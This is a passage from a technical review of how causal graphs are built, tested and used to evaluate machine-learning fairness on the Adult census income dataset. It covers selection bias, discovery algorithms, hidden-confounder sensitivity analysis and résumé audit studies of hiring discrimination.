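| Younger men | 1,000 | 0% | 800 | 0% |
| Older women | 1,000 | 80% | 600 | 67% |
| Older men | 1,000 | 80% | 900 | 78% |

In the population, sex is unrelated to both age and marriage, and has no effect on marriage. In the file, 57% of the women and 47% of the men are in the younger group, and 29% of the women and 41% of the men are married. A researcher who assumed that sex has no causes, and took the difference in marriage rates as its effect, would wrongly conclude that being a man raises the chance of marriage by about 13 percentage points.

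Work is a common effect of sex, age and marriage here, and restricting the file to workers is a way of adjusting for it. The documentation of DAGassist, an R package for checking causal graphs, describes the general rule that adjusting for something downstream of a common effect creates a spurious association between that effect's causes.

Becker's filter for Adult has the same structure, because it kept only people with working hours and some income, and both can depend on sex, age and race. Sampling bias is therefore a plausible explanation, and the arrows could still be correct for the whole US population. Even then, reference effects computed from the file could still be wrong. The graph gives sex no causes, so those calculations treat the difference between the men and women in the file as the total effect of sex, and selection can change that difference.

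### Did subsampling repair the graph?

Plečko and Meinshausen changed the data to deal with the problem. They kept only the records of White people, which removed race as a variable. Because the file has more men than women at every age, they then dropped men at random until the two sexes had the same age distribution. This left 26,052 records, half of them women, and they describe the result as a dataset for which the graph is valid.

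In the invented file, the same matching would drop 300 of the older men, leaving sex and age unrelated. But among the older people, about 78% of the men would still be married, compared with 67% of the women, because dropping men at random doesn't add the wives missing from the file.

The matched records pass the test on age because Plečko and Meinshausen selected them to pass it, so the result isn't evidence for the graph. Matching would correct the selection bias if a person's chance of entering the file had depended only on sex, age and race, because people in the file would then be representative of people outside it of the same sex, age and race. But the filter used hours and income, which also depend on education, marriage and many other factors. The subsample also can't be used to study the effects of race.

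Plečko and Meinshausen added the sampling bias to their graph as a dashed line, and they wrote that the field did not yet have real datasets with agreed-upon causal graphs.

### Eight husbands for every wife

The relationship column lists 19,716 husbands and 2,331 wives, a ratio of more than eight to one. Every US husband in 1994 had a wife, so a file that covered both equally well would list about as many wives as husbands. The marital status column shows the same imbalance, with 61% of the men in the training set but only 15% of the women married and living with a civilian spouse.

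Sex can't have an effect on marriage as large as the 46-point gap in the Adult records. Men and women marry each other, and there are about as many adult men as women, so the share who are married must be similar for both sexes. Smaller differences are possible, for example because women tend to marry younger and are more often widowed. Most of the gap must come from which people the file includes.

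Wives without paid work explain only part of this, because most American wives had jobs in 1994. Another possible reason is that the filter used adjusted gross income, a tax figure. If the survey file records a jointly filing couple's income under one spouse, usually the husband, the other spouse would have no recorded adjusted gross income and would fail the filter. Some husbands' labels would then describe the couple's income. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why so many working wives are missing.

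Whatever the reason, the imbalance affects every graph that treats the link between sex and marital status in Adult as causal. Zhang, Wu and Wu's estimate of indirect discrimination and Nabi and Shpitser's odds ratio both include the paths through marital status, so much of each probably reflects which spouses were recorded. Adding hidden common causes like Nabi and Shpitser's would not fix this, because the graph would still not represent how people entered the file.

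### Testing a whole graph

A graph with many missing arrows can have hundreds of implications, and a few will usually fail even if the graph is good. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, propose judging the number of failures against a random baseline:

1. Count how many of the graph's implied independences the data violate.
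2. Shuffle the variable names at random while keeping the pattern of arrows, and count again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. The graph passes if at most 5% of the shuffled versions do as well as the original or better.

The shuffled versions of the graph also show whether the original makes distinctive predictions. If more than 5% of them imply exactly the same independences as the original, the test can't falsify the graph.

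Eulig and colleagues applied the test to three real datasets with generally accepted graphs. All three graphs passed, although the data violated 8% of the implied independences for proteins in immune cells, 22% for a network of computer services and 50% for the fuel consumption of cars. They describe a graph that passes as "corroborated (but not verified)". On the protein data, the graphs from two of three discovery algorithms failed because they were not significantly better than random.

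Adult was not one of their datasets. The test would be easy to run because it is available in DoWhy, the library that Robertson and colleagues used to fit their Adult graph. But some Adult graphs have very few implications to test. If age and nationality form one group in Chiappa's graph and the job variables form another, the graph has six parts: sex, demographics, marital status, education, work and income. Arrows connect every pair except sex and demographics, so the graph has only one testable implication. A random shuffle leaves that implication unchanged in 1 case out of 15, or 6.7%. That is above 5%, so the graph would count as unfalsifiable by this method. The implication can still be checked directly, and it fails in the Adult records.

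Eulig and colleagues point out that if an algorithm builds a graph from independences in the data, those independences can't also count as evidence for the graph. The PC algorithm built Zhang, Wu and Wu's graph from independences in the Adult records, so the graph's agreement with those records would be weak evidence that it is correct.

### An expert review of a different kind of graph

Experts can also judge a graph directly. *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports a review in which experts disagreed with only 1.78% of the arrows in an Adult graph for sex and 4.77% in one for race. Each graph has 46 variables, including the accuracy of a prediction program, several measures of its fairness and the settings of methods for improving fairness. The arrows show how these quantities affect one another when someone trains a program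 on Adult. The review doesn't support the graphs discussed in this section, because the graphs it covered have no arrows between people's sex, education and income.

The reviewers were six PhD students with experience in fairness or machine learning. Ji and colleagues showed them three random parts of each graph, with 15 variables per part, and asked them to mark wrong arrows and add missing ones. People who see a finished graph may accept any arrow that seems plausible, so their approval is weaker evidence than if they had drawn the same arrows independently. Ji and colleagues learned six graphs, one for each of two protected attributes in three datasets. The graphs had 138 arrows on average but only 14 in common, and even two graphs for the same dataset overlapped by only 30% to 50%. Still, the reviewers rejected few arrows in any of them. Ji and colleagues expected the graphs to differ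 between settings, so both Adult graphs could be largely right, but the reviewers may also have accepted arrows too readily.

### What a graph can pass without being right

A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it passes every test of this kind. Chiappa's six-part graph lacks only one arrow. Adding that arrow, from sex to demographics, would remove the graph's only failure, although sex does not affect anyone's age. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2024), in *Choosing DAG Models Using Markov and Minimal Edge Count*, propose also rejecting graphs that have more arrows than necessary. However, the simplest graph that fits a selected file need not describe how the data arose.

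Different graphs can also imply the same independences. Verma (2013), in *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies*, calls such graphs equivalent, and dagitty can list them. In the six-part graph, reversing the arrow between marital status and education changes none of the implied independences, so the test can't show whether Nabi and Shpitser or Johansson were right about which comes first. It also can't show whether Chiappa was right to leave out Nabi and Shpitser's hidden causes, because each of those causes links variables that already have an arrow between them.

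Researchers can sometimes test for a direct effect despite a hidden cause. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, study whether sex directly affected admission to graduate school at Berkeley in 1973, apart from its effect on which department people applied to. If there are no hidden causes, they can test whether sex and admission are unrelated within departments. If something unrecorded influences both the choice of department and admission, that test no longer works, and they use a set of inequalities instead. With the letters from the earlier invented table, sex can affect Y only through X if, for every value x,

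Σ_y max_a P(X = x, Y = y | A = a) ≤ 1

For managerial jobs, the sum is the larger of the two groups' shares of people with such a job and a high income, plus the larger of their shares with such a job and a low income, which gives 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. For other jobs, it is 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.62. Both sums are below 1, so the table passes, even though the model that generated it has a direct effect of 0.10. Passing therefore doesn't rule out a direct effect, though a violation would be evidence of one. Bhadane and colleagues also don't account for selection, which is hard to justify for Adult.

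Even the correct graph would not determine what would have happened to a particular person. Plečko and Meinshausen assume that people keep their rank, so a woman who works more hours than 60% of comparable women would, as a man, work more hours than 60% of comparable men. They call this assumption "not testable, not even in principle", because nobody's rank is recorded both as a woman and as a man. For categories such as occupation, their program chooses some counterfactual values at random.

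They defend the assumption because it keeps the change between the two worlds small, and because some influences on a person, such as genes and upbringing, might have stayed the same. They also argue that an outcome in which very successful people lost their high rank would be hard to call fair. None of these reasons is evidence that the assumption is true. If it is false, their method can still give the recorded men and women the same distribution of predictions, but it may be wrong about the hours and occupation a particular woman would have had as a man.

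## Repeating the evaluation with other graphs and hidden causes

Tests on the Adult records can rule out some causal graphs, but many others remain possible. Researchers can therefore repeat an evaluation with several graphs to see whether the result changes, as it often does on Adult. Three standard algorithms produce graphs with different paths from sex and race to income, and a rule about the order of events can determine whether a predictor looks fair. Hidden common causes are a harder problem because most of the algorithms assume there are none, so their graphs can all agree and still be wrong.

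### Three algorithms on the same records

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three causal discovery algorithms on the same Adult variables. They looked for directed paths from sex, race, age and marital status to income, meaning chains of arrows that all point toward income. They counted a path only if the algorithm had determined the direction of every arrow in it.

The PC algorithm drew a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths through marital status, household role, work class and weekly hours. GES drew far fewer arrows, with a direct path from sex but no directed path from race. FCI (Fast Causal Inference) found only one directed path from any of the four traits, from marital status to income, and left most other relations unresolved.

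PC and GES differ in how much evidence they require for an arrow. PC keeps a connection if the two variables are significantly associated in every comparison it makes among similar people. GES adds arrows as long as they improve a score, then removes arrows where doing so improves it further. One common score, BIC, increases with fit and subtracts a penalty for each extra parameter. With 48,842 records, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than 0.5 × ln(48,842), or about 5.4, to improve the score.

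If half of all people have some trait, a difference of one percentage point between Adult's men and women is barely significant at the 5% level, so PC could keep the connection between sex and the trait. GES would leave it out, because the difference raises the log-likelihood by only about 2.2.

The penalty is much heavier for variables with many categories. If income already has arrows from sex, marital status and education, which have 2, 7 and 16 values, a full table of income probabilities has 224 cells. An arrow from race, which has five values, would add 896 cells, so it would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 4,800 to offset the penalty. GES can therefore leave out an arrow from race even if race affects income.

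FCI begins much like PC, but it allows for an unrecorded variable that influences any two recorded ones. It can rule out such a variable only when the data show certain patterns. For example, suppose two variables are unrelated to each other, both are associated with marital status, and neither is related to income among people with the same marital status. A hidden common cause of marital status and income would have made both variables related to income within that group, so FCI can draw an arrow from marital status to income. Nothing in Adult causes sex, so this pattern can't occur for sex. Without outside knowledge, FCI can't distinguish an effect of sex on working hours from an unrecorded influence on both.

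PC and GES both find a direct arrow from sex to income, but they assume there are no hidden common causes. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, doesn't confirm the arrow. The only path FCI does establish starts from marital status. Adult has eight husbands for every wife because of how people were selected for the dataset, and that selection could also have produced the pattern FCI used to establish the path.

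Zanna and colleagues don't treat the three graphs as equally credible, and they didn't calculate the size of any effect. They conclude that no single output justifies claiming that a discriminatory path does or doesn't exist, and they propose recording disagreements between outputs in a document called a Causal Card. For example, if GES finds no path from race, an auditor can report that result, but not that race has no effect on income.

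### Ten searches with and without a time order

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* turns such disagreement into a range of results. The researchers drew ten random samples with replacement from 39,073 Adult records, each the same size as the original. They searched each sample with BOSS, an algorithm that tries different orders of the variables and looks for the graph with the best score. Where BOSS left a connection without a direction, they listed every compatible graph. They then fitted linear equations to each graph, generated counterfactual records for 9,769 other people, and checked how three classifiers' predictions changed. None of the classifiers used sex as an input.

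They did all this twice. The first time, BOSS could draw any arrow. The second time, age, native country, race and sex had to come before all the other variables, and no arrows could connect these four.

To measure how much the graphs disagreed, the researchers calculated an entropy for each arrow. If p is the share of graphs that contain the arrow, its entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

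They averaged this over all arrows that appeared in at least one graph and divided by ln 2, so the result lies between 0 and 1. An arrow that appears in every graph contributes 0, one in 90% of the graphs contributes 0.47, and one in half of them contributes 1.

| | Any arrow allowed | Time order imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 470 | 16 |
| Entropy of all arrows | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Entropy of arrows among sex and the variables downstream of it | 0.65 | 0.76 |

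The paper also reports that ten searches with the time order gave 29 distinct results, which is impossible. The same number appears in its results for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, so it is probably a copying error.

Imposing the order left far fewer graphs, but the entropy went up. The researchers explain that the unrestricted searches had produced unrealistic arrows with high confidence, and that BOSS's results were less certain for the plausible arrows that remained. They suggest as a rule of thumb that a rise in entropy means the data don't support a new restriction. Their own result on Adult is a good reason to reject this rule. Entropy rose even though the order correctly ruled out marriage and occupation as causes of a person's sex, so entropy is a poor guide to which assumptions are true.

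Adding the time order also changed what the results suggested about fairness, from no discrimination with high uncertainty to unfairness against women with high confidence. The largest change was in the share of men predicted to have a high income who would have lost that prediction had they been women. This share had varied widely between graphs for all three classifiers, but with the time order it rose and varied less.

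A likely reason is that some of the unrestricted graphs had arrows pointing into sex. If occupation causes sex in a graph, changing someone's sex doesn't change their occupation. A classifier that doesn't use sex then makes the same prediction and passes the test.

Individual predictions were fairly stable even without the order. For the random forest, the least stable classifier, a person's counterfactual score had an average variance of 0.0046 across the graphs, or a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The standard deviation was around 15 points for the people with the least stable scores.

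These ranges come from resampling almost 40,000 records, so they reflect only sampling error, which is small in a file that large. They do not cover uncertainty about the choice of BOSS, the linear equations or the assumption that there are no hidden causes. The ban on arrows between age, race and sex is also doubtful, because the three are associated in this file.

### Can an equivalent graph reverse a result?

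*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether common advice on fair machine learning holds across equivalent causal graphs, which imply the same independences. On ten of Adult's variables, the GES algorithm left two connections without a direction, which gave four equivalent graphs. The PC algorithm left more connections without a direction and gave 32. In one GES graph gender influences occupation, and in another occupation influences gender. The researchers fitted equations to these graphs, generated artificial records from each, and trained classifiers on the records.

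The fairness measure was the gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly identifies people with high incomes. In the graph where gender influences occupation, leaving out weekly hours and marital status widened this gap by 0.15. In the other graph, leaving out variables narrowed it in every case, by up to 0.13. Keeping all variables would therefore be good advice only for the first graph.

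The arrow's direction probably did not cause this difference. If the equations are flexible enough, equivalent graphs can generate exactly the same records. The gap between men and women would then also be the same, because it depends only on the records and the classifier. The difference more likely comes from the simple equations, which fit the data differently when an arrow is reversed, or from the random choice of weights. In one comparison on Adult, two graphs differed only in their weights, yet a method of selecting variables widened the gap by 0.10 in one and narrowed it by 0.01 in the other.

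Three methods of selecting variables changed the gap by at most 0.02 on the original records, but by anywhere from −0.44 to +0.29 on the generated records. Monjezi and colleagues conclude that tests without causal graphs make fairness advice look more reliable than it is. However, on average, only 46% of the records generated from the GES graphs were close enough to real ones to pass the researchers' check, so imperfect simulation could explain much of the variation.

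They defend the arrow from occupation to gender by arguing that occupations shape how society perceives gender. But Adult records each person's sex, which a job doesn't change. The time order in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* would have excluded this graph.

### Does the ranking of methods hold?

Most people who run these tests want to know which fairness method is best, and the ranking could stay the same under a different graph even if the scores change. Zuo and colleagues scored six predictors on Adult under the CVAE and DCEVAE graphs. They measured the average size of the change in a person's predicted probability when that person's sex changes.

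| Predictor | Change, DCEVAE | Change, CVAE | Accuracy, DCEVAE | Accuracy, CVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses nothing downstream of sex | 0 | 0 | 78.6% | 76.0% |
| Zuo and colleagues' method | 0.016 | 0.013 | 79.3% | 79.5% |
| Penalty for changes between real and counterfactual records | 0.082 | 0.087 | 79.1% | 78.8% |
| Trained on reconstructed and counterfactual records | 0.185 | 0.172 | 80.5% | 79.5% |
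| Trained on real and counterfactual records | 0.209 | 0.202 | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.229 | 0.234 | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The methods rank in the same order by fairness under both graphs. In the accuracy ranking, only Zuo and colleagues' method and the one trained on reconstructed records swap places, and their accuracies differ by 0.05 percentage points under CVAE. The fairness ranking also stayed the same when the researchers treated effects through education as acceptable. Doing so lowered the figure for ordinary logistic regression under CVAE from 0.234 to 0.188, while treating effects through work class as acceptable made almost no difference.

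This supports the ranking less than it seems to, because the two graphs are so similar. They sort the variables into the same two groups and differ only in whether they include one hidden cause or two. Five of the six predictors also relied on the graph the researchers used to score them, so the test could not show how a method performs when its graph is wrong.

Even this small change altered the ranking on the law student data. Under CVAE, the average change was 0.066 for Zuo and colleagues' method and 0.104 for the penalty method. Under DCEVAE, the figures were 0.108 and 0.099, so the penalty method did better.

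### The cost of a wrong graph

A harder test gives a method one graph and scores it with another. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* did this with artificial data and found that a false graph made predictions less fair. That graph reversed arrows around a variable that was really a consequence of the outcome, like the car someone buys with their salary.

The false graph also made predictions slightly more accurate, lowering one method's typical error from 1.32 to 1.29, because the method could use a variable that the true graph excludes. On real data, a researcher would see the better accuracy but not the loss of fairness.

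In another experiment, the false graph omitted an arrow from the protected attribute to one of its effects. The attribute divided people into two common groups and two rare ones, each rare group with only 5% of people. In the true model, the effect was much stronger for the rare groups. For a predictor that uses only variables the graph marks as unaffected by the attribute, the omission increased the difference between the predictions the same person would get as a member of different groups. The difference grew by about 10% between the two common groups and by about 17% between the largest group and a rare one. A missing arrow can therefore do the most harm to a small group, for which the data also contain the least evidence of the arrow.

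In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose CF-ICG, a method that allows for some uncertainty about arrows by starting from a graph in which some connections have no direction. It sorts the other variables into those that the protected attribute definitely influences, those it definitely doesn't, and those it might. For every possible set of influenced variables, it calculates the counterfactual prediction and takes the highest and lowest results as bounds. It then adjusts the predictions so that even the worst case stays within a chosen tolerance.

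In a simulation with 20 variables, the bounds contained the true counterfactual difference for each of four groups of people. But three of the four ranges included zero. One ran from −0.102 to 0.197 when the true difference was 0.146, so someone who saw only the range couldn't tell which group the predictor favored.

Su and colleagues also deliberately removed or reversed between 20% and 60% of the arrows in the graphs. Every method got worse, but CF-ICG did so more slowly than the other methods. Su and colleagues think this is because CF-ICG uses only the arrows close to the protected attribute, so mistakes elsewhere in the graph have little effect on it.

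For the test on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, they ran the PC algorithm on the records, removed any arrows into sex, and drew one graph at random from those consistent with the result. They used this graph as the "ground-truth".

| Predictor | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all variables | 0.787 | 0.193 |
| Leaves out sex | 0.780 | 0.153 |
| Uses only variables that sex definitely doesn't influence in the learned graph | 0.704 | 0.097 |
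| CF-ICG | 0.753 | 0.043 |
| Uses only variables that sex doesn't influence in the random graph | 0.685 | 0.000 |

CF-ICG is much fairer here than the other practical methods, but it is slightly less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. That prediction would be perfectly fair and correct for about 76% of the people in Adult.

The predictor in the third row would have scored zero if the learned graph had been right about which variables sex can't influence. Its score of 0.097 suggests that the search made mistakes even when the reference graph came from the same algorithm. The random choice tests whether a method can handle undecided arrows, but it can't test for errors that all the candidate graphs share, such as leaving out a hidden common cause because PC assumes there are none.

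Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2025) report in *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning* that algorithms learn more accurate graphs when they include the background knowledge that fairness problems naturally provide, and that this also benefits fairness assessments. For Adult, such knowledge includes that a job can't change someone's age, but not whether parents' wealth influences both marriage and income.

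### A hidden cause in a linear model

A small invented model shows how a hidden cause can make a direct effect appear where none exists. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, let M be a numerical measure of job level, and let Y be income in a convenient unit. Let U be an unrecorded factor that helps people get better jobs and higher pay within those jobs.

M = 0.5·A + U + E_M

Y = M + U + E_Y

A, U and the noise terms E_M and E_Y are independent. U, E_M and E_Y are normally distributed with mean zero and variances 1, 1 and 2. Sex has no direct effect on income, because A doesn't appear in the equation for Y. Being a man raises job level by 0.5 and therefore income by 0.5.

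A researcher who doesn't know about U would regress income on sex and job level and find that a woman's expected income is 0.25 higher than that of a man with the same job level. The man's job level includes 0.5 from being a man, so the woman's U and E_M must sum to 0.5 more than his. U and E_M have equal variances, so on average half of this difference, or 0.25, is in U, which adds directly to income.

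In general, the expected value of U for someone with a given sex and job level is 0.5·(M − 0.5·A). Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

Expected income = 1.5·M − 0.25·A

The regression therefore gives sex a coefficient of −0.25. This makes it look as though employers pay men less than women in the same jobs, although the true direct effect is zero. The apparent effect through job level is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 instead of 0.5. The two errors cancel, so the total effect is still correct at 0.5.

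More records would make the estimate more precise without reducing its bias. With 40,000 people, half of them men, a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient would typically run from about −0.28 to −0.22, which excludes the true value.

The error would disappear if the researcher knew how strongly U affects income, but the records don't contain this information. The three models below have different weights for U in the equation for income, but their other numbers are adjusted so that they all generate exactly the same distribution of sex, job level and income.

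| Weight of U in the income equation | Direct effect of sex | Effect through job level | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The same records are thus compatible with a direct effect against men, none at all, or one against women.

Errors of this kind could matter for the published estimates on Adult. In the earlier invented example about wealthy parents, a hidden cause of marriage and income lowered the estimated direct effect of being a man by 5 percentage points. Zhang, Wu and Wu estimated a direct effect of 2.5 points. If a hidden cause had lowered their estimate by the same amount, the true effect would be about 7.5 points, which is above their threshold of 5 for discrimination. Nobody knows whether such a cause exists or how strong it would be.

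### Varying the strength of the hidden cause

A sensitivity analysis extends the approach in the table above from the small model to a full one. The researcher recalculates the result under different assumed strengths of the hidden cause. Experts can then judge whether a hidden cause strong enough to overturn the conclusion is plausible.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) develops a sensitivity analysis for counterfactual fairness. Its five-step procedure represents a hidden common cause of two variables as a correlation between their noise terms.

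1. Fit a model without hidden causes, calculate everyone's noise terms and train a predictor on them. This predictor is counterfactually fair if the model is right.
2. Choose a correlation between the noise terms and refit the equations with that correlation fixed.
3. Generate each person's counterfactual record from the refitted model.
4. Calculate the noise terms of that record with the original model, as a user of the predictor would, and make a new prediction.
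5. Average the squared differences between the old and new predictions.

A researcher can try a range of correlation values when there are two variables, but with more variables, an algorithm has to search for the most harmful combination of correlations below a chosen limit. Setting every correlation to the limit may be impossible, because correlations constrain one another. For example, if one variable has a correlation of p with each of two others that are uncorrelated, p can't exceed about 0.71.

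Kilbertus and colleagues applied the method not to Adult but to the grades and test scores of law students and to a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, with race as the protected attribute in both. For the law students, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then faster again. The researchers suspect that the first rise comes from a slight error in the form of the equations and the last from numerical problems. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. The survey data showed a similar pattern.

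In both datasets, the predictors built to be fair had lower figures than two ordinary predictors at every correlation, but this favors the fair predictors less than it seems to, because the figures measure different things. The fair predictor's figure is how much its output changes between a person's real and counterfactual records, while an ordinary predictor's figure is how far its output on the real records is from the fair predictor's. An ordinary predictor's output could be far from the fair predictor's and still change little when someone's race changes.

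Linearity is another reason why the fair predictors remained fair. Suppose M and Y are both attributes that a predictor may use, like the law students' grades and test scores. Someone unaware of U would calculate the noise term of Y as Y − 1.5·M + 0.25·A. If A rises from 0 to 1, M and Y both rise by 0.5, so the noise term changes by 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 0. A predictor that uses this term is still counterfactually fair, even though the equation for Y has the wrong direct and indirect effects. In a purely linear model, a hidden cause of two mediators distorts the estimates of these separate effects but not of the total effect, and counterfactual fairness depends on the total effect.

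That protection fails if the hidden cause also influences the protected attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues allow correlations among the other attributes, but not between those attributes and race. On Adult, their analysis would therefore not cover family ancestry, which influences both race and native country. It also assumes numerical variables with added noise, so it would need changes to handle categories such as occupation.

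Two 2024 studies also deal with this problem, according to Zanna and colleagues. *The Fragility of Fairness*, by Fawkes and colleagues, shows that causal conclusions about fairness can be sensitive to assumptions about hidden causes. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, by Schröder and colleagues, develops a sensitivity analysis for cases where the data don't fully determine the causal effects.

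### Agreement among graphs with the same gap

A result that stays the same across several graphs doesn't depend on the arrows that differ between them. This is useful if those arrows are in dispute. For instance, if a method remained the fairest whether marriage came before education or after it, nobody would need to settle that question before choosing the method.

Some results are stable across graphs only because the graphs share an assumption. In every graph where sex has no causes, hidden or recorded, the total effect of sex on income equals the raw gap between men and women, which is 19.45 percentage points. The way people were selected into the Adult file gives good reason to doubt that assumption.

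A simulation in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* shows how a shared mistake can produce a narrow range around a wrong answer. A protected attribute A influenced a variable X₁, which a logistic regression used for its predictions. The researchers ran 100 resampled searches. When they required only that A come first, 58% of the people with a negative prediction would have received a positive one if A had changed from 0 to 1, with a range of 50% to 67% across the graphs. They then replaced that requirement with a ban on the arrow from A to X₁, so every graph left out the influence that made the predictor unfair. The figure fell to 0.4%, with a range of 0% to 7%, even though the same predictor was just as unfair as before.

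The entropy measure does not detect such a mistake, because it includes only arrows that appear in at least one of the graphs the searches found. Here, forbidding the correct arrow lowered the entropy for A and the variables downstream of it, from 0.61 in searches with no restrictions to 0.26.

The search algorithms used on Adult, PC, GES and BOSS, share at least two assumptions. They assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the way people were selected into the data created no associations. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* lists both assumptions for BOSS and acknowledges that real data often violate such conditions. More searches of this kind would add graphs that also leave out hidden causes and selection effects. Adding a graph like Nabi and Shpitser's, which has a hidden common cause of marital status and income, would be a stronger test. Under that graph,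 the Adult records don't determine the direct effect of sex, even if the other graphs give similar estimates of it.

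## Evidence from outside the dataset and the step to claims about discrimination

Trying more graphs on the Adult data can't show how an employer would have treated the same worker under a different name. Experimenters can test this by sending employers made-up applications under different names. Their results are the closest to ground truth in research on discrimination, but they measure callbacks for job interviews, whereas the Adult data covers incomes. Calling an effect discrimination also requires a moral judgment, which neither an experiment nor a dataset can provide.

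### What random assignment measures

Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent 4,870 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They took first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, choosing names far more common among White babies than Black babies, or the reverse. They dropped any name that people in Chicago did not connect with the expected race. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, the researchers randomly assigned a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, to one résumé and a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, to the other.

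Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because names were assigned to résumés at random, the gap of 3.2 percentage points estimates the effect of the name without requiring an assumed causal graph. If callbacks are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 4.7 points.

The gap was 2.3 points for the weaker résumés and 4.1 points for the stronger ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan emphasize that better credentials helped Black applicants less. But the difference between the two gaps is barely larger than its standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

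Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), ran a much larger experiment, with 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 big companies. They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent up to eight applications for each job. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names. The results for gender show that an average effect of zero can hide discrimination in both directions. Employers contacted men and women at about the same rate on average, but some companies favored men and others favored women. The gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, more than the average racial gap of 2.1 points.

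Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications in response to 9,220 ads for new college graduates. In the April version of their paper, callback rates in management occupations were 28% to 43% lower for several groups, including Black men, Black women and White women, than for White men. The gaps varied systematically with the tasks that jobs involve. In the paper's model, discrimination increases with the share of hiring decisions that rest on subjective judgment rather than on anything verifiable.

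Nabi and Shpitser interpret résumé experiments as tests for a direct effect. The employer sees the same qualifications whichever name is on the résumé, which corresponds to holding the mediators fixed. They quote a US appeals court, which wrote in 1996 that the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same".

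### From a callback to an income

None of these gaps can serve as the reference effect that Adult lacks, partly because gaps in callbacks can't be converted into gaps in income. Bertrand and Mullainathan write that they can't translate their results into gaps in hiring or earnings. If each application independently had the callback rates they measured, 64% of White applicants and 49% of Black applicants would have at least one callback after 10 applications, a gap of 15 percentage points. After 50 applications, the figures would be 99% and 96%, a gap of 3 points. So the same discrimination could make Black applicants lose many jobs or mainly take longer to find one, depending on how many openings there are. Its effect on pay would also depend on which jobs they missed.

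Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the racial callback gaps in different industries and occupations with racial wage gaps in census data and found no apparent correlation. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the callback gaps did not differ significantly from one another, which left little variation to correlate.

The experiments and Adult also cover different people. The applications were mostly for clerical, sales and entry-level jobs, few of which would have paid $50,000 in 1994. Adult leaves out everyone who worked no hours, including people who found no work because employers never called them back. Discrimination in hiring could even make the gap in Adult look smaller, because it keeps some of the people it hurts most out of the data.

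Experiments that vary the name on a résumé change what one employer believes at one moment. They hold schooling, first job and everything else on the résumé fixed. The race or sex recorded in Adult may have influenced all of these for a real person, so the experiments can't measure its total effect.

Hiring audits don't measure the direct effect in an Adult graph, because the same act can be direct in one graph and indirect in another. Suppose an employer refuses to interview women for managerial jobs. In a graph of the hiring decision, this refusal is the direct arrow from sex to the callback. In a graph for Adult, it is part of the path from sex through occupation to income, because it pushes women into other occupations. The direct arrow from sex to income covers only differences that remain among people with the same recorded occupation, hours and other mediators. Even if Zhang, Wu and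 Wu were right that Adult contains no direct discrimination against women, it wouldn't follow that employers treated men and women alike. A method that removed only the direct effect would leave the effect of this employer's discrimination in the predictions.

The experiments can still help in judging graphs because they are good evidence that employers respond to perceived race. A graph in which race has no path to income, like the one GES found, therefore needs a strong defense. But the experiments don't show how large the effects along the missing paths should be.

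### Other thresholds, states and years

More census data can show whether a result depends on how Adult was constructed. The reconstruction by Ding and colleagues keeps incomes in dollars, which let them vary the threshold between high and low incomes. The original threshold of $50,000 lies at the 88th percentile of income for Black people and the 89th for women, so a program that predicts a low income for every woman is right about 89% of the time. A logistic regression was right for 92.7% of women and 85% of people overall, but its apparent success with women comes mostly from the threshold. Changing the threshold changed both the differences between groups and the accuracy lost by applying fairness methods.

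An invented example shows how much a threshold can matter. Suppose the median income is $20,000 for women and $30,000 for men, and the logarithm of income is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both groups.

| Threshold | Women above it | Men above it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 35.5% | 61.9% | 26.4 points | 1.7 |
| $50,000 | 6.3% | 19.7% | 13.4 points | 3.1 |
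| $80,000 | 1.0% | 5.1% | 4.1 points | 4.9 |

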